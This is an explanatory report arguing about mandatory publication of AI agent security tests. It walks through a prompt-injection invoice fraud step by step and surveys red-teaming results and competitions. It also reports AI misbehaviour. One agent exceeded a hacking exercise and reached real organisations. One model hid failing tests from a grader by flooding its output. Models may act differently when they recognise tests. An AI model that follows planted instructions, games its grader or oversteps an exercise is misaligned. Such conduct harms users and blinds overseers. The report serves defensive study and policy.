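# Mandatory publication of security assessments and internal testing procedures for AI agents

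## What a publication requirement for AI agents would cover

A publication requirement for AI agents would oblige the firms that build them to publish how they test the agents' security and the results. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, with limited human involvement. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by sending an email or moving money, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if a person acts on it. An attacker who manipulates an agent can also use whatever the agent has access to.

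*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews replies to a US government consultation on agent security. It reports wide agreement among people who build, sell and study agents that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats holds back adoption. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, found that most developers share little about safety or how they evaluate it.

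### An agent that reads email and pays bills

Suppose the bookkeeper at a small building firm connects an agent to the firm's mailbox and payment account. Every Friday the bookkeeper types "pay this week's invoices". Without further instructions, the agent searches the mailbox, opens the attachments, matches each invoice to a supplier and submits the payments.

The payments agent has two parts. The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The ordinary software around it, known as scaffolding, fetches the emails, passes them to the model and carries out its tool requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding that equips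 it with tools. Staufer and colleagues used a stricter definition for their index, requiring an agent to manage at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside itself and cope with vague instructions. The payments agent meets that definition too. The firm that builds and offers it is the agent developer. That firm may have made the model or may rent it from another company, in which case there is a separate question of which company should publish.

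Products close to this example are already on sale. OpenAI offers always-on agents called dots. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. US subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet, and dots will soon get their own email addresses, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

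### How a hidden instruction redirects a payment

The attack that agent developers worry about most is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them.

1. The attacker emails the firm what looks like a routine invoice from its timber supplier. Beneath the visible text, in characters too small or too pale for a person to notice, sits another sentence: the supplier has changed banks, so update the account number before paying.
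2. On Friday the bookkeeper gives the usual instruction. The scaffolding fetches the week's messages, this one included.
3. The scaffolding passes everything to the model as one body of text: the developer's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the contents of the emails.
4. The model works out the next action. If it treats the hidden sentence as part of the job, that action is a request to change the supplier's bank details.
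5. The scaffolding carries out the request, and then the payment. To the bank this is a valid transfer from an authorised account. The bookkeeper gets a summary that lists the timber invoice among the week's payments.

The attack depends on step 3. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions clearly from untrusted data. Current agents generally have to combine the two into a single input, so an attacker can exploit this by writing data that looks like an instruction.

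Criminals have started hiding instructions to AI agents in emails and on websites. Barracuda, a security company, described an invoice email with a hidden block telling an AI assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a vendor's payment details (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). An employee still had to read the assistant's summary and wire the money. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 invoice fraud in which invisible text told any email agent to forward the invoice to accounts payable. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers websites with concealed text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These reports give little idea of how often such attempts work.

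A developer's own testing provides better evidence that the attack can work from start to finish. OpenAI trained an AI system to hunt for prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which this automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email while doing the task and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent's defences, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

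### Why testing the model is not enough

The same sentence hidden in an email can have different outcomes in three products built on the same model, depending on what the agent can do. If the agent can only read and summarise mail, the worst result is a misleading summary. An agent that can also send mail could leak documents. In an explainer on prompt injections, OpenAI describes an agent that is asked to answer overnight emails and ends up sharing the user's bank statements. If the agent can make payments, the firm using it can lose money before anyone has read anything.

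OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT protects against data theft by disabling live browsing, agent mode and deep research, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

Permissions matter as much as tools. The bookkeeper's agent might be allowed to pay anyone any amount, to pay only suppliers on an approved list, or to pay only after a person clicks "confirm". Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also recommends it for payments. But even a careful bookkeeper will approve a fraudulent payment if the confirmation screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the new account number.

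Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose the hidden sentence gets the agent to record a false account number for the timber supplier. The firm could then delete the email and still pay the attacker next month. Research teams have carried out similar attacks. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four successful attacks from a ten-day period, one of which used poisoned memory. A test that starts every attempt with a blank memory would miss this problem.

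*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 submissions to the NIST consultation. Many of the firms and institutes that responded thought agents were distinctive because they combine delegated authority, lasting memory and many-step action at machine speed. This matters for a publication rule because test results for a bare model reveal fairly little about a payments agent built on it, and the agent's own results mean little unless the reader knows which tools, permissions and memory it had during the test.

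### Four things a developer could publish

A security assessment comprises one or more tests of whether an agent can be made to act against its user, its operator or third parties, along with the findings. Developers that publish anything about their assessments often use a system card, a document released with a model or agent that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for an early browser agent, identifies prompt injection as a risk and lists the safeguards against it, including confirmation prompts before critical actions.

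But "system card" describes a format, not how much information the card must include. When OpenAI launched Atlas, the programmer Simon Willison looked for details on prompt injection and complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the launch post mostly pointed to an earlier product's card. A law that only required a system card would leave most of the important choices to the developer, so it is more useful to ask which of the following the card must contain.

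The developer writes the test plan before any testing. For the payments agent, the plan might commit the developer to trying hidden instructions in emails, PDF invoices and calendar invitations, with payment approval switched on and then off. It might also define any transfer to an account the user did not choose as a failure. Most of the plan's value comes from recording it publicly before the tests begin (registration), because outsiders can then notice if the developer never publishes the PDF results.

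The testing procedure specifies the attacks, the number of attempts, the setting, the safeguards and what counts as failure. NIST's experiments, for example, used simulated workspace, travel, chat and banking environments. Each scenario paired a legitimate task for the agent with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the agent counted as hijacked if it completed the malicious task. A developer can describe a procedure in general terms, such as "We hid instructions in invoice attachments", or publish the exact wording of every attack, and the risks differ greatly between these two levels of detail.

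Published results can be a single attack success rate (the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack worked), a breakdown by type of harm, or a full log of what the agent did. A developer can also disclose that a test took place without publishing its method or results. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot did this with an outside firm's penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) of Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents.

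Most incidents happen after launch. An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that a system did harm or behaved dangerously, in use or during testing. If the building firm loses $40,000 to the fake timber invoice, the loss won't appear in any pre-launch assessment. An incident can expose a gap in the earlier tests, but someone has to notice it first, and the bookkeeper may find out only when the real supplier calls to ask for its money.

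### Four audiences

The audience for the material matters as much as its contents. Members of the public, including the bookkeeper, need short answers about whether a stranger's email can make this agent pay the wrong person and whether switching on approval prevents it. Journalists and consumer groups would probably read much of the material for them.

Business buyers have a narrower interest. A bank choosing an agent for its payments department wants results for a configuration like its own. It may have enough bargaining power to get them under a confidentiality agreement, but the building firm does not.

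The testing procedure matters most to outside researchers, because without it they cannot repeat a test or find flaws in it. NIST publicly released its improvements to the test software it used so that others could build on them.

Reporting to a regulator in confidence is not publication, because the regulator can keep the report to itself. Regulators could receive everything, including working attacks, and could ask for more. A confidential report may do a lot of good if the regulator has the staff to read it and the power to act, but it gives the bookkeeper nothing to compare and the researcher nothing to check. A private briefing for a large customer has the same limitation. Redaction is a middle option between full publication and confidentiality, in which the developer publishes a document but removes parts of it, for example to protect security or trade secrets.

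NIST made a similar distinction in its consultation. It asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they were mandatory or public, and separately how companies could keep disclosures secure when sharing them with one another.

### The main arguments

Supporters of a requirement first argue that buyers cannot judge an agent's security by using it. The bookkeeper can use the payments agent for a month without learning whether it would resist a hidden instruction, so a developer has trouble winning customers by making its product secure. Some of the harm also affects people who never chose the agent, such as the supplier whose money went elsewhere or the client whose documents leaked. And developers who are free to choose will find it easier to publish good results than bad ones, which is known as selective publication.

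Opponents' most obvious worry is that attackers could use detailed procedures and results to find an agent's weaknesses before the developer has fixed them. Testing and reporting also cost money, and Wallsten and Lam point out that compliance costs burden smaller firms more. Some of what a developer would have to reveal, such as how its safeguards work, may be a trade secret that competitors would want to copy. Finally, readers could misinterpret the published results. NIST's testers raised the success rate of attacks on one agent from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for it, so a low rate may mean that the test was weak rather than that the agent is secure.

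## How agent security is tested and what the results mean

NIST's testers raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81% without changing the agent. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the test, and anyone using it has to know how the tester set up the test.

### The choices behind a test

A tester starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. For the payments agent, the obvious attacker is a stranger who can email the firm but cannot log in to anything. An attack through such an email is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's rules. The success rates of the two can differ widely. In OpenAI's August 2026 results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic reported, about 0.05% of direct attacks worked, compared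 with 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate was roughly 75 times higher. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. An advertisement that quoted only the 99.99% would be accurate but almost useless to the bookkeeper, who is worried about indirect attacks.

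AI agents can cause harm even when no one attacks them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had reported in the model's system card that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Prompt injection tests measure only whether an agent ignores instructions from third parties, so an agent can do well on them and still overstep its user's instructions.

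The tester also picks a surface, a channel through which the agent acts or an attacker can reach it, such as a browser, a code editor or a connected account. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on several surfaces. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

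Testers must then build a simulated task environment, with a mailbox full of plausible email, a bank and some suppliers. NIST started from AgentDojo, an open-source test kit from ETH Zurich, and spent several days fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding more harmful goals for the attacker. The new goals included running a program from an untrusted address, stealing all of a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three.

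Simulations can miss weaknesses that exist only in the real product. VentureBeat reported that days after Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for office work, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor got it to leak confidential files. Cowork's sandbox blocked most outside addresses but trusted Anthropic's own, and the researchers got the files out through those. A test of the model in a simulated office built by someone else would not have included this route.

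The choice of attacker probably matters most. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker, human or program, changes the attack in response to what the agent does. NIST's team developed its new attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on held-out ones, so the high success rate did not come from fitting the attacks to the examples. The attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, which they were not designed for.

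This makes a result of zero hard to interpret. By May 2026 Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, could no longer breach Anthropic's latest models in coding environments. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it therefore had Gray Swan train a stronger version. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran without safeguards, this version breached it in 60% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts. The older Opus 4.6 had scored zero in February, which may have been due as much to a weak attacker as to the model's resistance.

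The tester must also decide what counts as success, such as whether an attack has worked if the payments agent changes the supplier's account number but then asks the bookkeeper to check it. NIST looked separately at five malicious tasks whose average success rate was 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to copy a user's five largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand. The average doesn't show that running a malicious script succeeded often and could enable many other attacks, or that stealing files succeeded less often but would do a great deal of damage.

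An attack success rate also depends on which attacks testers count. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model viewed, because a model that takes another route through a website may never see the planted text. If testers plant 100 attacks, the agent sees 50 and 10 of those work, the success rate is 20% of attacks seen or 10% of attacks planted. Both rates are defensible, but readers need to know which one a report uses.

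Finally, the tester runs the agent with its safeguards on or off. Anthropic's safeguards include probes, small detectors that look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. Safeguards can change which model ranks as more secure. In the browser tests in the Opus 4.8 card, with both models reasoning before they acted, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, compared with 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, the rates were 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.4% for Mythos Preview. A buyer needs the figure for the version on sale, and VentureBeat points out that firms building on Anthropic's programming interface get the model without the safeguards that produced the 0.5% rate.

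Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. A payments agent that refused every invoice would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in coding with safeguards on, and Anthropic defended this as a better balance between security and false alarms. Nobody outside the company can judge that balance without a figure for how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

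### From one attempt to two hundred

Developers use "attack success rate" for two different quantities. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and it means little unless the reader knows the number of attempts per scenario.

Take an agent with a per-attempt rate of 2%. Suppose every scenario is equally risky and every attempt is independent of the others, like rolls of a die. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that 200 in a row fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance of at least one success is

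1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98, or about 98%.

In general, with a per-attempt rate p and k attempts, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose instead that the agent always falls for the attack in 2% of scenarios and never does in the rest. The per-attempt rate is still 2%, but the per-scenario rate now stays at 2% too, no matter how many times the attack is repeated in each scenario.

A developer could truthfully publish a "2% attack success rate" for either agent, but the building firm would face very different risks. If the risk is evenly spread, a fraudster who keeps sending altered invoices will almost certainly get paid eventually. If it is concentrated, one kind of fraud out of 50 works every time and the rest never work, so the developer needs to find and fix that one.

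Real agents fall between these two extremes. If attempts are independent, the share of scenarios breached at least once in k attempts must lie between the per-attempt success rate, p, and 1 − (1 − p)^k. The more unequal the scenarios are, the lower that share is. In the coding tests of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, Anthropic reported a per-attempt rate of 2.09%. If every scenario were equally risky, about 98.5% would be breached after 200 attempts. The measured figure was 37.5%, or 15 of 40 scenarios, so the risk was heavily but far from completely concentrated. If the 2.09% and 37.5% figures describe the same attempts, the attack worked about 5.6% of the time in those 15 scenarios and never in the other 25.

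The results for NIST's five malicious tasks follow the same pattern. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried the same 57% risk per attempt, at least one success in 25 attempts would have been almost certain for each task, so the attacks must have worked far less often on some tasks than on others.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. An adaptive attacker learns from failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. If so, applying the formula to the success rate of early attempts gives too low an answer.

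Which model looks safer can depend on which of the two rates is used. In coding without safeguards, Opus 4.8's per-attempt rate was 7.03%, three times Opus 4.7's 2.34%. After 200 attempts, the attacker had breached Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios and Opus 4.7 in 60%. A press release could use the same table to describe the newer model as three times as vulnerable or slightly less vulnerable.

When anyone can buy an agent, it is safer for a test to assume that an attacker gets many attempts, such as 200. A bookkeeper would surely notice 200 strange invoices, but the attacker can subscribe to the same agent, practise on that copy and send the building firm only the invoice that worked.

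### What open competitions have found

A competition brings in many more testers than a developer's own, who are few and think in similar ways. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes one that Gray Swan ran with the UK AISI. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios and submitted 1.8 million prompt injections. More than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules, for instance by accessing forbidden data or making an illicit financial transaction.

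Dividing those numbers gives a success rate of about 3.3%, which is nearly meaningless as a measure of risk because the 1.8 million attempts include beginners' efforts, half-formed ideas and near-copies of attacks that had already failed. The more useful finding is that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between an agent's robustness and the size or capability of its model, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable agent is the safest.

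The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit behind the hijacking tests, helped analyse a later Gray Swan competition that dealt only with indirect injection. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, which worked as coding agents, computer-operating agents and agents with other tools. At least one attack succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. That is unsurprising given the number of attempts, but the models also differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found, which suggests that a common test can separate better products from worse ones.

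CAISI reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models did not work on the robust ones. A developer that tests a strong new agent with attacks collected from older, weaker ones will therefore tend to overestimate its security.

Benchmarks become outdated for this reason. Gray Swan and the UK AISI turned the best attacks from the first competition into a standard test. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.8 card that the chance of a breach within 100 attempts on this test was 9.6% when the model reasoned before acting, but warns that the test is now too easy to tell recent models apart.

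Anthropic's replacement was a one-week contest in which expert attackers competed for prizes. They did not know which model they faced, which was good design because it kept them from going easy on a favourite. However, the comparison with rivals was uneven, because Claude models ran without their extra safeguards while competitors' models ran with whatever protection their customers would get. Claude still did better, which makes the result more impressive. If it had done worse, it would have been unclear whether the model or the missing safeguards were responsible.

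Because of the scoring rules, the success rate in that contest partly reflects how patient the participants were. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, and Anthropic calculated the rate over all attempts. A participant who succeeded on the third try added one success and two failures, while one who needed ninety tries added one success and 89 failures.

### Why nobody can rank the published cards

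The Opus 4.8 card is unusually detailed, but even its own results are hard to compare with one another. All figures below are for the model with "thinking" on, meaning it writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Surface | Attacks | Scenarios | Attempts that worked, safeguards off / on | Scenarios breached, safeguards off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated attacker trained on older models | 40 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 57.5% / 37.5% (200 attempts) |
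| Operating a computer | Automated attacker used for the Opus 4.7 card | 14 | 7.14% / 5.11% | 50.0% / 57.1% (200 attempts) |
| Browser | Written by professionals against Opus 4.7 | 129 | 31.5% / 0.5% | 62.8% / 3.9% (10 attempts) |

The browser attacks in the table came from people and those in the other rows came from programs, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the surface from that of the attacker. The browser may still be the most dangerous surface without safeguards and the safest with them, but the table does not establish this. In the computer-operating row, the share of scenarios breached is higher with safeguards than without. That row covers only 14 scenarios, so each one is worth about seven percentage points. Anthropic traced the increase to a single scenario in which none of 200 attacks worked without safeguards and one of 200 worked with them.

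OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, gave the model a score of 0.963 (higher is better) for robustness to known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside accounts such as email. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998, VentureBeat reports. If the score is simply the share of attacks the model resisted, this small drop means that the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

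GPT-5.5's 3.7% can't be meaningfully compared with Opus 4.8's browser results because the tests were different. OpenAI replayed known attacks through connected accounts, while Anthropic used new attacks from professionals on web pages. The 3.7% is less than an eighth of Opus 4.8's 31.5% without safeguards and about seven times its 0.5% with safeguards, but neither ratio shows which model is more secure. GPT-5.5 might do far better or far worse than 31.5% on Anthropic's browser test, and its 0.963 score doesn't help predict which.

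VentureBeat also notes that the scales are incompatible, but it wrongly describes the browser attacker as adapting in real time. According to Anthropic, the professionals developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and the company then reused them on the other models, so the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, the per-attempt rate was 40.0% for Opus 4.7 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but some of this apparent improvement may exist only because the attacks were designed for the older model.

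Comparing a company's results over time is no easier, because the tests change. Anthropic reported that when it introduced Claude Opus 4.5, its adaptive browser attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards of the time. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from a harder test, so the increase does not show that security got worse. Opus 4.8 had reduced the attack success rate on the previous automated browser test to nearly zero.

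Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and Anthropic reported that its largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a separate Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Both results are strong, but the Gray Swan comparison is more informative because it gives both models the same number of attempts.

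The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, since testers chose them and a criminal will look for a situation they left out. Even if they were a random sample, finding none vulnerable would show only that the true share of vulnerable situations is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A true rate of 1% would still matter for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' web pages a day.

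OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also used to train the model's defences, according to TechRepublic. One technique worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would hope for such a drop after this training, but a new attacker that uses different methods might succeed much more often. GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks worked, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an improvement if OpenAI kept the test the same.

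Google has published a good deal about its testing methods. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. But according to VentureBeat, the launch material for Gemini 3 claimed greater resistance without giving an absolute rate. PromptArmor, an outside firm with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, has tested Carbon, a version of the newer Gemini 4. It says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which simulates long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which any attack has beaten that model. If that is right, every other known benchmark would have given Gemini 4 Carbon a misleading perfect score.

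Anthropic's latest release, on November 9, 2026, consists of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The contents of Mowshowitz's long review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that the products' joint system card again has a section on prompt injection. Because the two products share a model and a card, it is easy to quote a figure for the wrong configuration.

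### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. But a model may detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the supplier's name looks invented or the mailbox contains only twelve emails. If it is then more careful than usual, the measured rate will be too low.

Suppose the payments agent obeys hidden instructions in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Only the other 20% of tests show its ordinary behaviour, so the measured rate is 20% of 10%, or 2%, which is a fifth of the real rate. Running the test a thousand more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

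Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, reasoning that nobody can get hurt. A tester who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the result overstates or understates the risk.

There is decent evidence that current models can tell tests from real use. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how realistic records of its work were, and the model very consistently rated records of real use inside the company above records of tests, apart from one narrow group of tests. Researchers also found traces of test awareness in the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to make models less aware of being in a test, behaviour changed only moderately. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was part of Anthropic's tests of the model's general conduct and did not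 measure whether test awareness lowers the success rate of prompt injection.

Prompt injection tests may be less distorted than other tests when a model detects signs that it is being tested. If the model stops because text in an invoice looks planted, it has done what the bookkeeper would want, whether it attributes the text to a criminal or a tester. The problem is greater in tests of what an agent does on its own initiative, because a model that detects signs of a test can behave well until the test ends.

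Developers now attach this warning to their own results. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on test awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

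A model can also manipulate the system that grades its work. During internal use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded one case in which an automated grader kept sending the model back to work because some software tests were failing. The grader could see only the most recent part of the record, so the model decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the failures out of view. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. But many security tests rely on another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and even rare behaviour of this kind could hide the failures those tests are meant to catch. For its browser tests, Anthropic used an ordinary program that checks what happened in the environment, which is harder to deceive.

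VentureBeat reported that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the same model, and that the company acknowledged a model with bad aims could influence the system built to measure it. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk because it had seen no sign of dangerous aims. Outside readers can assess that judgement only because Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model this way.

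### The least a report must state

A published result needs the following before anyone can interpret it:

- the version of the product, with its tools, permissions, memory and safeguards as they stood during the test;
- the threat model and the surfaces the testers covered;
- who or what wrote the attacks, against which model, and whether they could adapt to this one;
- the number of scenarios and the number of attempts in each;
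- what counted as success, how the testers checked it, and which attempts they left out of the count;
- the per-attempt and per-scenario results as raw counts, with serious harms separate from trivial ones;
- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same safeguards;
- any sign that the model recognised the test, and how the testers looked for it.

None of this requires a developer to print a working attack. For the payments agent, it could fit into a paragraph like this one:

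> We tested version 4.2 in September with memory and all safeguards turned on and payment approval turned off. Two outside specialists spent two weeks hiding instructions in emails and PDF invoices, revising them based on how this version responded. They tried 60 scenarios 50 times each and excluded no attempts. Bank records showed that the agent paid the wrong account in 36 of 3,000 attempts, spread over 9 scenarios. It completed 94% of ordinary payment runs. We searched its written reasoning for mentions of a test and found them in 2 scenarios.

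From this paragraph, a buyer could work out that 1.2% of attempts succeeded, that a persistent attacker got through in 15% of scenarios, and that nobody had tested calendar invitations or the effect of payment approval. The buyer could not tell whether the developer had run four such tests and published the best one. Only a record made before testing can solve that problem.

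## What agent developers have disclosed about tests and incidents

Few developers publish anything as informative as that sample paragraph. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 prominent agents gives the fullest picture of what developers had published by the end of 2025. Since then, several developers have disclosed that their own agents got into real organisations' systems. Developers mostly chose what to publish and when, so the record gives a fair idea of what a voluntary system produces.

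### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 agents. They kept those that the public could use without programming skills and that either attracted a lot of interest or came from a large or influential developer. That left 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

For each product, the team filled in 45 fields, ranging from price to emergency stops. They used only public information and did not test how the agents behaved. Seven team members divided the work by type of field rather than by agent, which helped keep the standard consistent across products, and a colleague checked every entry. Developers then had four weeks to send corrections.

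Eight of the fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Across all fields, 227 of 1,350 entries were empty. If both counts define an empty entry the same way, only about 8% of entries outside the safety fields were empty, so these developers were not especially secretive about their products in general.

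The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent does its work. Half of the agents had a link to a general safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but these frameworks describe how a company intends to manage risk and contain no test results for particular products.

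Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But elsewhere in the same paper, they describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. Careful readers can evidently disagree about whether a card belongs to an agent or to its underlying model, and a law requiring "a system card for each agent" would face the same problem. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, those four were also the only ones whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

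### Claude Code, Comet and Breeze

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product for which Staufer and colleagues found information for all eight safety fields. They could fill in one field each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. The filled entries average 14 words. The team recorded whether information existed without judging the quality of the tests, so a complete set of entries doesn't show that a product was tested well.

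Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is among the most autonomous products in the index. Once users give it a task, they have little opportunity to step in before it finishes. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but the team found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing. Outside researchers had disclosed more about Comet's security than Perplexity had. During 2025 they reported several prompt injection weaknesses, including one that could extract data from connected services.

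HubSpot provides plenty of documentation for its Breeze platform, including certifications such as SOC 2, an auditing standard for how a company protects its customers' data. These may reassure a buyer about how HubSpot stores files, but a bookkeeper can't learn from them whether hidden text in an invoice could make an agent redirect a payment. HubSpot also can't foresee every agent its customers will set up, and the customers can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

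Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. This is a problem for the building firm, which may well find its payments agent on a business platform.

### How much weight the gaps can bear

An entry of "none found" means the team found no public information. A developer that tests its agent every week but publishes nothing gets the same entry as one that has never run a test. The index therefore measures publication, and its figure of 25 out of 30 cannot be read as the share of agents that went untested.

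The developers could easily have filled the gaps by pointing to documents the team had missed. About 23% of them replied, and the replies were substantive for only 4 of the 30 agents. The lack of substantive replies makes it somewhat more likely that the documents did not exist, though some requests may have gone unread. The team read sources in English and Mandarin and may have missed material in other languages. It also chose large, prominent products, so the index is a poor guide to small developers.

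The two editions of the index do not establish whether developers are becoming more open. The 2024 edition covered more systems in less depth and included agents from academic groups, which were more willing to answer questions. The AI Agent Index reports that its 2025 edition kept only nine fields unaltered and added 16 new ones. A change in the percentages could easily come from differences in the sample or the questions. Both editions found serious gaps on safety.

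The 2025 figures are also nearly a year old. Agent developers have published a good deal since December 2025, including Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 by surface, OpenAI's connector score for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's account of how it secures its dots, and the joint card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But these disclosures come from two companies that already published more than most, so the gap between the leaders and everyone else may have widened.

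### The incidents of 2026

Disclosures about incidents grew much faster than disclosures of test results. Most of the main incidents began when an agent being tested for hacking ability, with the usual safeguards off, reached systems outside the test.

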